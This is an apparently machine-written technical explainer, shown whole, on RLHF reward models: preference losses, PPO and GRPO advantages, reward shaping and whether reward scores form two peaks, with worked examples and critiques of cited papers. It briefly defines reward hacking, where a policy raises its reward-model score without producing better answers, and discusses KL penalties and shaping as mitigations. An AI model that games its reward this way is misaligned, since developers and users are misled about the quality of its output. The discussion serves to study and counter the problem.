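# Bimodal reward model scores and the style bias of hand-crafted reward shaping

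## What are reward models and reward shaping?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which estimates how much a human rater would like the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage in which a large language model writes responses, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. Developers often adjust the scores before training on them, a practice called reward shaping. For example, they may subtract points for length, add points for correct formatting, or squeeze extreme scores into a fixed range.

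The scores of many responses form a distribution, which is bimodal if it has two separate peaks. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) reports that the unadjusted reward model gave a wide, bimodal distribution, and that hand-crafted shaping narrowed it but introduced a bias towards certain response styles. Whether shaping has the same effects elsewhere depends on where the scores come from and how training uses them.

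### From comparisons to scores

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against the reward model. It credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method in its present form. Before collecting feedback, developers normally fine-tune the language model on human-written answers and save a frozen copy of the result, called the reference policy. The version they continue to train is called the policy.

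Suppose we sample the policy four times on the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" and get the answers below. The base scores, which are the reward model's outputs before any adjustment, are invented.

| Answer | Content | Length | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Correct: yeast makes gas | 60 words | 1.2 |
| Medium | Adds how the dough traps the gas | 150 words | 1.4 |
| Full | Adds kneading, temperature and timing | 300 words | 2.0 |
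| Wrong | Credits the salt | 90 words | −0.6 |

Developers mostly train reward models on comparisons instead of numerical ratings. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, presents this as a way to handle inconsistent ratings. One rater may give an answer a seven and another a five, but the two may well agree on which of two answers is better. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, describes pipelines in which another language model supplies the preferences instead of a human.

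The usual reward model, in Wu's description, is a transformer (the same kind of network as the language model itself) with an extra output layer that produces a single number. It scores each response separately. The data are comparisons, though, so developers need an assumption that connects the two, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model: the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their scores. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write it as

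P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the response that won the comparison, y_l the one that lost, and R the reward model. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The full answer about bread outscores the short one by 0.8, so the formula puts the chance that a rater prefers it at σ(0.8), or 69%. Against the wrong answer the margin is 2.6 and the chance 93%.

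Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters actually made become probable. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

and developers minimise its average over the dataset. If the rater did prefer the full answer to the short one, the loss on that pair is 0.37. If the rater preferred the short one, the loss is 1.17, and the correction pulls the two scores towards each other.

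The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, deals with this by shifting the scores before reinforcement learning so that the human demonstrations average zero. Shifting the scores for just one prompt doesn't change the loss either, since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

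### From scores to updates

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts x and over responses y sampled from the policy π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. For a single response, the KL term is the logarithm of the policy's probability for that response divided by the reference policy's. Suppose training has made the full answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, which reduces the answer's score from 2.0 to 1.77.

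The penalty exists because a reward model only approximates the raters. A policy can raise its score without writing anything better, which is called reward hacking. Shen and colleagues note that the problem worsens as the policy moves away from the reference. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied β when training Gemma2-2B, a small open model. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but raised the share of responses that a separate judge model preferred to the starting model's.

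The objective does not specify how a score changes the network. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names PPO and GRPO as the dominant algorithms in current pipelines. Both subtract a baseline from the score to get an advantage, then make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. They differ mainly in the baseline. PPO uses a learned critic, while GRPO uses the mean score of a group of responses (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024).

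Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. The reward model's score is added at the last token, and each token has its own share of the KL penalty. The critic, a second network trained alongside the policy, estimates from the unfinished response how much reward is still to come. If it predicted 1.0 for an answer about bread and the full answer receives 2.0, the tokens that led to the higher reward get positive advantages, and the update raises their probability. Clipping keeps each update small. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, such as 20%, in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective.

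Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and measures each against the rest:

Â_i = (R_i − μ) / s

where R_i is the score of response i, μ the mean score of the group and s the group's standard deviation. Every token of the response receives the same Â_i. The clip works as in PPO, while the KL penalty stands in the objective as a separate term and does not enter the reward. The four bread answers have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.97, which gives the full answer an advantage of 1.03, the medium one 0.41, the short one 0.21 and the wrong one −1.65. If all four had scored the same, numerator and denominator would both be zero, and in practice the group would contribute no update from its scores.

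### Adding a term and transforming the score

Casper and colleagues say an advantage of RLHF is that people can communicate a goal without specifying a reward function by hand. Developers still specify parts of it by hand, and Yang and colleagues list response length, format, style, grammar and readability among the targets of these additions. The terminology is confusing because Chu's paper and the one by Fu and colleagues both have "reward shaping" in their titles but use it to mean different operations.

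For Chu, shaping is addition. The shaped reward, the one that training actually uses, is

R(x, y) + α · S(x, y)

with S a shaping term and α its weight. Chu's own S is a small trained network, but a hand-written rule fits the same slot. A teacher who deducts a mark for every page over the limit is doing this to an essay grade. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) supplies a working example from a GRPO run with four responses per prompt. Its length penalty is zero while a response stays within a tolerance band around the length of the true reply. Outside the band the penalty grows linearly, with a heavier weight on responses that are too short, up to a cap of 0.25 in one domain and 0.40 in another.

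A cruder rule will do for the bread answers. Subtract half a point for every 100 words:

| Answer | Base score | Penalty | Shaped reward | GRPO advantage before | GRPO advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Medium | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Full | 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| Wrong | −0.6 | 0.45 | −1.05 | −1.65 | −1.70 |

The three correct answers are now in reverse order, and the update pushes hardest towards the short one. The weight sets how many points an answer loses per 100 words. Below about 0.22 points, the original order survives. Above 0.40, the correct answers are in reverse order, and above roughly 1.24, the full answer also falls below the wrong one. Whether half a point is a sensible rate depends on whether the full answer scored 2.0 for its content or its length, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell.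 *Length Value Model* (2026) points out that a direct length penalty changes the objective. Potential-based shaping, an older method from reinforcement learning, instead leaves the best policy unchanged under stated conditions.

Fu and colleagues use "shaping" to mean applying a function f to the base score R. The functions they compare include clipping scores to a band around the running mean and rescaling them by the running minimum and maximum. They propose σ(R − R_ref), where R_ref is the reward model's score for a response from the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that the policy's response beats the reference response, so it always lies between 0 and 1. With R_ref at 1.0, the full answer about bread gets 0.73, the medium one 0.60, the short one 0.55 and the wrong one 0.17. The order is the same as before, and length affects these values only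 through any influence it already had on the base score.

A score transformation can still change which policy training favours, because training maximises the average score. A policy that alternates between the full answer, which scores 2.0, and the short answer, which scores 1.2, averages 1.6. That beats a policy that always gives the medium answer and earns 1.4. Capping every score at 1.3 makes the full and medium answers tie, so the alternating policy averages 1.25 and the medium-answer policy now does better, with 1.3.

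Some methods fit neither description neatly. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the task reward by a length factor instead of adding a length term, arguing that a policy can exploit an added term independently of how well it does the task. The result depends on the response's length as well as its score, so in that respect it is closer to a shaping term than to a score transformation.

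### What a score distribution describes

A score distribution shows how many responses in a set scored near 2, how many near 0, and so on. It depends on both the reward model and the set of responses. For the four bread answers, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.97. Without the wrong answer, it falls to 0.34, even though the reward model and prompt are the same.

The choice of prompts matters as much. Suppose the policy also answers a hard question about tax law, and its four attempts score between −3.2 and −2.4. Seven of the eight pooled scores now fall into two clumps, one above 1 and one below −2, and the gap is due to the difference between the questions. Variation among responses to one prompt is called within-prompt spread, and variation in the average score across prompts is called between-prompt spread. A histogram of scores from many prompts combines both kinds of spread.

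The distribution of scores also depends on the policy that writes the responses, which changes during training. Fu and colleagues observe that a policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so its scores relative to the reference's start close to zero. They rise as training succeeds, so a histogram from the end of a run can look quite different from one from the start, even though the reward model is the same.

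Chu's histogram covers 2,000 held-out pairs of responses, and its base scores have a standard deviation of 0.80. If these are ordinary preference pairs, each contains one preferred and one rejected response, so the sample is split evenly between the two by construction. Responses sampled directly from a policy need not split evenly.

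## Are reward model scores really bimodal?

A claim that reward model scores are bimodal can refer to any of three distributions, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

| Distribution | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many responses to one prompt | The response | Scores of 1,000 answers to "Why does bread dough rise?" |
| Scores pooled over a dataset | The prompt and the response | Scores of the bread answers, the tax answers and thousands of others together |
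| Many verdicts on one response | The verdict | 100 separate judgements of the full answer about bread |

Pooling can create peaks, as it did with the bread and tax answers, but it can also hide them. Suppose every prompt gets some good answers and some bad ones that score three points lower, and the average score per prompt ranges from −5 for the hardest prompts to 5 for the easiest, with most prompts in between. Each prompt's scores have two peaks, but the pooled histogram has one broad hump because good answers to a hard prompt score about the same as bad answers to an easier one.

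An ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the distribution of its scores for one response is a single point. A wider distribution requires a panel of raters or a reward model with some built-in randomness.

### How to tell two peaks from one

The simplest check is to look at a histogram, but the result depends on the bin width. With 1,000 scores in 20 bins, a typical bin holds 50 scores, and that count varies by about 7 by chance. With 200 bins, a typical bin holds 5 scores and the count varies by about 2, so small bumps appear everywhere. Very wide bins can merge two real peaks.

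Hartigan's dip test needs no bins because it uses the cumulative curve, which gives the fraction of scores at or below each value. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper until the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the curve with this shape that is closest to the data's curve, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between the two. We then compare the dip with those of same-sized samples from a flat distribution, the usual borderline case. If very few of those dips are as large, a single peak is a poor explanation of the scores. A small dip is weaker evidence for a single peak than a large dip is against one, because the test can easily miss a second peak in a small sample.

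Another approach is to fit one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the scores, then a mixture of two, and compare the fits using the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

Here n is the number of scores, k the number of fitted parameters and L the likelihood of the scores under the fitted curve. A lower BIC is better. One Gaussian has two parameters, a mean and a variance. A mixture of two Gaussians has five: two means, two variances and the share of scores in one of the groups. With 1,024 scores, the three extra parameters add 20.8 to the BIC, so the mixture has the lower BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 10.4.

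The mixture can win this comparison when there is only one peak. A second Gaussian improves the fit to almost any shape that isn't a bell curve, including a single hump with a long tail. Even two real groups can add up to one hump. A Gaussian curves downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards further out. Halfway between two Gaussians of equal size and width, both have the same curvature, so their sum has a valley there only if the halfway point is more than one standard deviation from each mean. **With equal weights and variances, the means must therefore be more than two standard deviations apart.**

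Groups of unequal size must be farther apart to produce two peaks. If they are three standard deviations apart, the smaller group must contain at least about 19% of the scores to form its own peak. With a smaller share, it only thickens one side of the larger group's peak.

### Many responses to one prompt

Faria and Smith (2025) give the most direct evidence of two peaks in an appendix to *Sample, Don't Search*, a paper on using a reward model to improve a language model's answers at the time of answering, without further training. They picked nine random questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and drew 1,024 answers to each from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. They then scored the answers with the matching Tulu reward model and fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to each question's scores.

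They report that the scores consistently had two peaks, with different means and variances, with all three reward models they used. Each histogram covers a single question, so differences between questions can't explain the two peaks.

The evidence has gaps, though. Faria and Smith plot the histograms for only one of the three reward models, and they report neither a dip test nor a comparison with a single Gaussian. All nine prompts are also maths problems with a right answer. Scores for poems, whose quality varies by degrees, might be distributed differently.

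Their two-Gaussian description also makes it possible to calculate what training would do to the scores. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

so it takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies them by a factor that grows with the score. If the reference policy's scores are a mixture of two Gaussians, Faria and Smith show that the best policy's scores are too. Each group keeps its variance, its mean rises by the variance divided by β, and its weight is multiplied by

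exp(μ / β + σ² / (2β²))

before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Here μ and σ² are the group's original mean and variance.

Suppose two groups of equal size have mean scores of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, and β is 1. Training raises the means to 1 and 4, and the higher group's share grows from 50% to 95%. The lower group is then too small to form its own peak. Training could therefore turn a distribution with two clear peaks into one with a single peak, even without a shaping term.

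The formula gives stranger results when β is small. If the lower group has a standard deviation of 1.5 and β is 0.1, nearly all the weight moves to the lower group, and its mean rises to 22.5, 15 standard deviations above where it started. This happens because a Gaussian assigns a tiny probability to even enormous scores. A sample of 1,024 answers gives no reason to think that responses with such scores exist, so a good fit around the peaks doesn't justify predictions that depend on the extremes.

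Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, also scored many responses to one prompt, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every possible one-token response instead of sampling responses from a policy. That meant about 128,000 responses for reward models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

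Scores had a positive skew in all ten open reward models studied. Most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the average, which gives the distribution a long right tail. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution, and here it ranged from 0.07, which is almost symmetric, to 1.76. Asking for the "best" thing ever gave the same positive skew, and asking for the "worst" also left a tail of high scores.

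Skewness doesn't measure the number of peaks, so these figures alone can't rule out a small second peak. They do show why a two-Gaussian fit needs checking, since a second Gaussian would improve the fit to a long right tail even if the distribution had only one peak.

The results of the two papers are compatible because they come from very different kinds of responses. A token vocabulary contains fragments of code, pieces of words and many kinds of blank space, which a trained language model would almost never give as an answer. Faria and Smith scored answers that a model had written. Reinforcement learning also uses sampled answers, so their histograms are the better guide to the scores within one GRPO group, at least on maths problems and early in training.

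### Scores pooled over a dataset

Chu's claim about bimodal scores concerns a pooled distribution. The comparison covers three versions of the reward on the same 2,000 held-out pairs:

| Reward | Standard deviation | Chu's description |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0.80 | Wide and bimodal |
| Base reward with hand-crafted shaping | Not given | Narrower, but biased towards certain response styles |
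| Base reward with learned shaping | 0.35 | More concentrated, with a higher mean |

Chu covers the hand-crafted version in a single sentence, without describing its terms, which could be a length penalty, a format bonus or something else. Chu also gives no measurement of the style bias and does not say which styles gained. The effect is plausible, but the sentence gives other researchers too little detail to try to reproduce it.

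Chu counts learned shaping's higher mean, 1.1 against 0.8, as an advantage, but it means little when the zero point is arbitrary. Chu also claims 37% lower reward variance, but a fall in standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.35 would reduce the variance by 81%. The two figures may come from different measurements, but Chu doesn't explain how they relate.

Chu also credits learned shaping with better separation between high-quality and low-quality responses, again without giving a figure. If half the responses are good and half are bad, the gap between their average scores is at most twice the overall standard deviation. The gap could therefore be up to 1.6 points in the base scores but only 0.7 after learned shaping. The two groups could still overlap less than before if the spread within each group shrank by a larger factor than the gap between them, but Chu reports neither the spread nor the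 gap.

Whether a standard deviation of 0.80 is wide depends on the reward model. In the one-token experiment, Christian and colleagues found that score variances ranged from below 0.001 to about 12 across ten reward models given the same prompt. So "wide" in Chu's comparison can only mean wider than the other two curves.

Chu gives no dip test or fitted mixture for the two peaks, so we can only judge how plausible they are. An even split between winners and losers doesn't guarantee two peaks. Suppose the winners' scores and the losers' scores are both Gaussian with the same spread, and that scores within a pair are independent. Two peaks then require means more than two standard deviations apart. At that distance, a random winner outscores a random loser 92% of the time. **The split would therefore produce two peaks by itself only if the reward model ranked more than 92% of the pairs correctly.**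 If the two scores in a pair tend to rise and fall together, as they may when some prompts score higher than others, the required accuracy is higher.

Reward models usually fall well short of this on human preference data. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of 21 reward models and language-model judges on the preference part of the PPE benchmark, and the results range from 52% to 71%. Under the assumptions above, 71% accuracy puts the average winner only about 0.8 standard deviations above the average loser, so the pooled scores form a single hump.

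Chu doesn't report the base reward model's accuracy on the 2,000 pairs. It may have been unusually high, or the peaks may reflect differences between prompts rather than between winners and losers. A histogram that coloured winners and losers separately would help distinguish these explanations, as would one that subtracted each pair's average score.

The choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of reward model. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which people have verified the better response. ArmoRM, the top model at the time, correctly ranked 96.9% of the ordinary chat pairs but only 76.8% of the pairs in a harder section with trick questions and subtle differences. The same arithmetic gives two peaks for the ordinary chat pairs and one for the harder pairs.

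The benchmark's score plots also show no standard shape. Across the RewardBench data, Lambert and colleagues found that few of the reward models they tested gave Gaussian scores, even fewer had scores centred on zero, and none did both. It is unsurprising that few were centred on zero, since the zero point is arbitrary. The scarcity of Gaussian scores is more informative, but it doesn't establish that the scores have two peaks, because skewed and flat-topped distributions aren't Gaussian either.

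These reward models also date from 2024, and the benchmark combines very different tasks: 1,431 pairs on maths and code, 740 on safety and 814 on chat. A different mixture could change the shape of the score distribution. Lambert and colleagues left open which distribution would be best for reinforcement learning.

### Many verdicts on one response

Wang and colleagues propose a reward model that is random by design. Its output layer is a diffusion head, a small network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a score remains. A frozen language model's internal representation of the prompt and response guides this process. Different starting noise gives a different score, so repeated runs on a single response produce a distribution of scores.

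Wang and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and one response, for which they collected 100 scores from each of three reward models:

- The diffusion model's scores fell into several well-separated regions.
- ArmoRM, which is deterministic, gave the same score every time.
- DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a language model that writes out a judgement before giving a score, produced one narrow peak. Its scores vary only because it chooses some of its words at random.

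They describe this as a qualitative illustration based on a single example. It shows that a diffusion head can produce several peaks, but not how often it should. To study that, they used datasets in which several people had judged the same material.

In HelpSteer2-Disagreements, people rated individual responses from 0 to 4. Raters differed by two points or more on the helpfulness of 43% of responses, and their ratings fell into separate clusters for 28%. The figures for correctness were nearly the same. In MultiPref, people compared two responses, and in 46% of the examples some raters preferred one response overall while others preferred the other. But disagreement depended heavily on what raters were judging. They agreed completely about harmlessness on 87% of the examples.

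The diffusion model's peaks partly follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues converted its scores to the same 0 to 4 scale and counted how often they occupied separate regions. For helpfulness, the results were:

| Human ratings of the response | Share with several peaks in the model's scores |
|---|---|
| Differ by at most one point | 37.6% |
| Differ by two points or more | 55.5% |
| Include both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

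The increase supports the idea that the model's peaks are linked to human disagreement. But more than a third of the responses on which raters nearly agreed also got more than one peak, so a second peak is weak evidence that people would disagree about a particular response.

A comparison with the full set of human ratings also gives mixed results. Wang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into another. For helpfulness, the diffusion model's distributions were 0.80 points from the human ones, compared with 1.03 when the dataset's overall distribution of ratings was used for every response. The model also had the smaller Wasserstein distance for correctness, but the overall distribution did slightly better on two other measures of distance.

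Even if the scores sampled for one response have several peaks, the scores used for training may not. For standard scoring, Wang and colleagues average the samples, 32 by default, into a single number. If half the samples for a response are −0.8 and half are 0.8, the average is zero. A response whose samples are all close to zero also averages about zero, so the two responses fall into the same bin in a histogram of averaged scores.

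## Why does preference training spread scores apart?

Preference training can widen a distribution of scores without splitting it. Tripling every score in a one-peaked histogram would make it three times as wide but still leave one peak. Bimodal scores therefore need a further explanation, and there are several candidates, which can operate together.

### Gaps that keep growing

The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is −log σ(d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. It falls as d grows and never reaches zero.

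| Gap d | Loss | Fall in loss per extra point of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Training can always lower this loss by widening the gap between the two scores, but each further increase lowers it by less. If gradient descent adjusted the gap directly, widening it from 4 to 5 would take about 2.7 times as many steps as widening it from 3 to 4.

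Disagreement among raters sets a limit. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer response A to response B. The average loss is then

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

where d is now A's score minus B's. This is lowest when σ(d) = p, so the best gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). With 75% of raters on one side, that is ln 3, or 1.10. With 95% it is ln 19, or 2.94. Only unanimous raters leave the gap without a limit.

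Real raters agree only 63% to 73% of the time on three widely used preference datasets, according to figures cited by Wang and colleagues. If each rater independently picks the better response with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then implies a p of about 75%, and agreement of 73% implies about 84%. If all pairs were equally hard, the best score gaps would be 1.1 and 1.7 points. Two scores that far apart have a standard deviation of about 0.6 to 0.8, so the 0.80 that Chu reports for the base reward needs no special explanation.

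The limit holds only if the network gives similar pairs similar gaps. Most datasets contain one verdict per pair, and a large network can memorise the verdicts. For example, raters might choose the longer response in 75 of 100 similar pairs. A network that treats the pairs alike reaches its lowest average loss, 0.56, with a gap of 1.10. A network that memorises each verdict can lower the loss to 0.018 by giving those 75 pairs a gap of 4 and the other 25 a gap of −4, but this extra spread comes entirely from fitting noise.

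Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the part of the network where this growth happens. A reward model computes its score by multiplying a hidden state h, the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt and response, by the weights W of the output layer. The gap is therefore

d = ‖W‖ · ‖h_w − h_l‖ · cos ψ

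where h_w and h_l are the hidden states for the winner and the loser, the double bars denote the length of a vector, and ψ is the angle between W and the difference in hidden states. Across several models and four training runs of each, ‖W‖ stayed close to its starting value of one. With ‖W‖ at one, a gap of 4 requires hidden states at least 4 units apart. In two 3-billion-parameter models, the average distance between the hidden states rose throughout training, and so did its variance.

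Hong and colleagues argue that the growing variation in the length of hidden states is the main reason reward models do worse on unfamiliar data. To test this, they trained reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 examples. ArmoRM's scores stood in for human judgement, so the correct ranking was always known. They compared the ordinary loss with several alternatives:

- Adding terms that push winners' scores above zero and losers' below it, which should enlarge the gaps, consistently lowered accuracy.
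- A hinge loss, which stops widening a gap once it reaches a set margin, sometimes beat the ordinary loss when the responses came from unfamiliar language models.
- Dividing each gap by the combined size of the two scores, so that it can never exceed 1.41, gave worse results in every test.

The added terms and the hinge loss fit the proposed explanation. The division failed, which suggests that the size of a score carries some useful information and shouldn't be removed entirely.

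Their own remedy is to penalise the square of the average score in each training batch, with winners and losers counted together. They say this restrains extreme scores, and they give a gradient proportional to each response's score. But that is the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. The formula they print has the same gradient for every score in the batch. Scores of 10 and −10 average zero, so they incur no penalty.

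The printed formula could still reduce some of the spread. Averaged over random batches, the penalty equals the square of the overall mean plus the variance of the pairs' average scores divided by the number of pairs in a batch. It therefore discourages differences between prompts, though only weakly when batches are large. It doesn't directly limit the gap within a pair, yet Hong and colleagues measured much less variation in the length of hidden states when they used their penalty. If their code penalises squared scores instead, it would limit the gaps directly, and the result would be easier to explain.

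The benefits were also uneven. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 70.0% against 70.1%. Reinforcement learning results were more favourable. In a small-scale run, ArmoRM's scores for the policy stopped improving halfway through with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalised version led to 40% shorter responses and a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat responses.

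Comparing the score gaps with held-out verdicts would show whether the gaps have grown too large. Where the gap is 2.94, about 95% of raters should prefer the higher-scoring response. If only 80% do, the gap should have been 1.39. Growing gaps make the score distribution wider, and they may or may not also create peaks. To check for peaks, we could rescale the held-out scores to the same standard deviation after each pass through the training data. If only the width of the distribution had changed, the rescaled histograms would match.

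### Winners and losers

Faria and Smith suspect that the Bradley-Terry loss produces the two peaks they found on grade-school maths questions, because it encourages the model to separate responses into preferred and non-preferred clusters. They attribute the bell shape of each cluster to the central limit theorem, arguing that a network's output is a sum of billions of random variables. They test neither idea. The second argument is also not rigorous, because the standard theorem assumes independent terms and those inside a trained network depend heavily on one another.

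The loss does not require scores to form two clusters. It depends on differences between scores, and the same response can win one comparison and lose another. If raters prefer the full answer about bread to the medium one, and the medium one to the short one, the loss is lower when the medium answer's score falls between the other two. By contrast, the loss with added terms that Hong and colleagues tried pushes every winner's score above zero and every loser's below it. Training one reward model with each loss on the same data, then comparing their score histograms, would directly test Faria and Smith's suggestion.

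Two clusters could still emerge if winners in the data have much in common with other winners, and losers with other losers. In that case the reward model should also pass the 92% accuracy threshold given earlier for independent Gaussian scores with equal spread. The threshold comes from the probability that a winner outscores its loser:

Φ(D / √2)

where D is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which must exceed 2 for two peaks, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If scores within a pair have a correlation of ρ, the threshold becomes Φ(√2 / √(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 97.7%.

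RM-Bench results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 allow a rough check. Hong and colleagues used this open reward model as their example of ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The last column converts its accuracy into a distance between the mean scores of winners and losers, under the same assumptions.

| Type of prompt | Accuracy | Implied distance between means, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
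| Code | 53.4% | 0.1 |
| Maths | 62.1% | 0.4 |
| Chat | 69.2% | 0.7 |
| Safety | 95.9% | 2.5 |

Only the safety prompts pass the threshold of two standard deviations. Elsewhere, the winners' and losers' scores would merge into one hump.

The smaller experiments by Hong and colleagues support the same conclusion, even though ArmoRM's preference labels contain none of the noise of human ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. For an ordinary reward model, τ was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new language models. Ignoring ties, the model ranked 85% and 79% of pairs correctly.

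Accuracy can be much higher on training pairs than on new ones, because the model can memorise the training verdicts. A histogram of training pairs could therefore have two peaks while a histogram of new pairs from the same source has one. Chu used held-out pairs, so memorising the verdicts on those pairs can't explain the result.

### Right and wrong answers

The responses themselves may fall into two kinds. An answer to a maths question is right or wrong, and an answer to a dangerous request usually either refuses or complies. If raters care about that difference, a good reward model should score the two kinds differently. The peaks would then reflect a real difference between the responses, and the high accuracy on safety prompts fits this explanation.

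Faria and Smith's accuracy figures for grade-school maths make it doubtful that the scores cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones. With 1,024 answers per question, the highest-scoring answer was correct on 74.3% of questions, while the most common final answer was correct on 86.3%. So on at least 12% of questions, the most common answer was right and the highest-scoring one was wrong.

But the top score depends on the extreme end of the distribution and is weak evidence about the two peaks. Suppose half of the 1,024 answers are right, with a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and half are wrong, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A random right answer outscores a random wrong one 97% of the time, and the histogram has two clear peaks, one for right answers and one for wrong. Yet the best right answer and the best wrong answer would each score about 4.5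 on average, so choosing the top-scoring answer would yield a right one only about half the time.

Faria and Smith also chose answers by a vote that gave more weight to those with higher scores. On the same grade-school questions, this was 85.2% accurate, slightly worse than an equal vote. On MATH500, a set of more advanced problems, weighting raised accuracy from 49.4% to 53.0%. A reward model that separated right from wrong answers cleanly should have helped on both. But the weights grow exponentially with the score, so a few wrong answers with very high scores can outweigh many right ones.

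Labelling each answer as right or wrong would show whether correctness causes the two peaks, and it would be easy because every question has a known final answer. If correctness is the cause, plotting right and wrong answers separately should give one peak each. The peaks should also change size with the difficulty of the question, so the lower peak should nearly disappear when the language model gets a question right 98% of the time. If both peaks remain among the right answers alone, something else must separate them, such as whether an answer shows its working or stops before the end.

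Faria and Smith also trained a separate reward model for maths, which could provide a useful comparison. They chose its training pairs using the known answers, with 64 pairs per question. The preferred responses in these pairs are correct by design, so training encourages the model to separate responses by correctness. A general reward model learns from many kinds of preference, including those about tone and length. If its peaks followed correctness just as closely, the responses would be a more likely source of the peaks than the way the pairs were chosen.

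### Prompts with different averages

Since shifting all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, the loss leaves each prompt's average score undetermined.

Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are about cooking and half are about tax. Scores for each cooking prompt have one peak at 2, scores for each tax prompt have one peak at −2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The pooled histogram has two peaks and a standard deviation of 2.24. If we subtract 4 from every cooking score, both groups peak at −2 and the pooled standard deviation falls to 1. The subtraction doesn't change the loss. The two peaks could exist even if the reward model ranked the answers to each prompt at random.

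The network's starting weights affect the averages, and so do features it has learned from other prompts. If raters usually prefer definite instructions to a list of exceptions, the network may score cooking answers higher than tax answers, even though no rater compared the two. The difference may partly reflect quality, or it may reflect only the topic, and ordinary preference data can't show which.

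*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses this freedom to add a constant to each prompt's rewards so that they average about zero. According to the paper, this helps keep training stable across prompts. Developers can therefore remove differences in average reward between prompts without changing any preference between two responses to the same prompt, but this doesn't establish how large those differences usually are.

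This explanation is easy to test if there are many responses to each prompt. We subtract each prompt's average score and plot the results again. If the peaks came from differences between prompts, they should disappear.

The same test is misleading with only two responses per prompt. Subtracting their mean puts the two scores at equal distances on either side of zero, which makes two peaks more likely. If the gaps between winners and losers are Gaussian, two peaks then appear once accuracy exceeds Φ(1), or 84%, instead of 92%. A dataset like Chu's would need more responses per prompt for this test to give a clear answer.

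### Rankings on a bounded scale

When raters rank several responses instead of choosing between two, a reward model can learn from every pair in the ranking. If its scores must stay within a fixed range, the optimal scores can form two clusters even when quality varies gradually.

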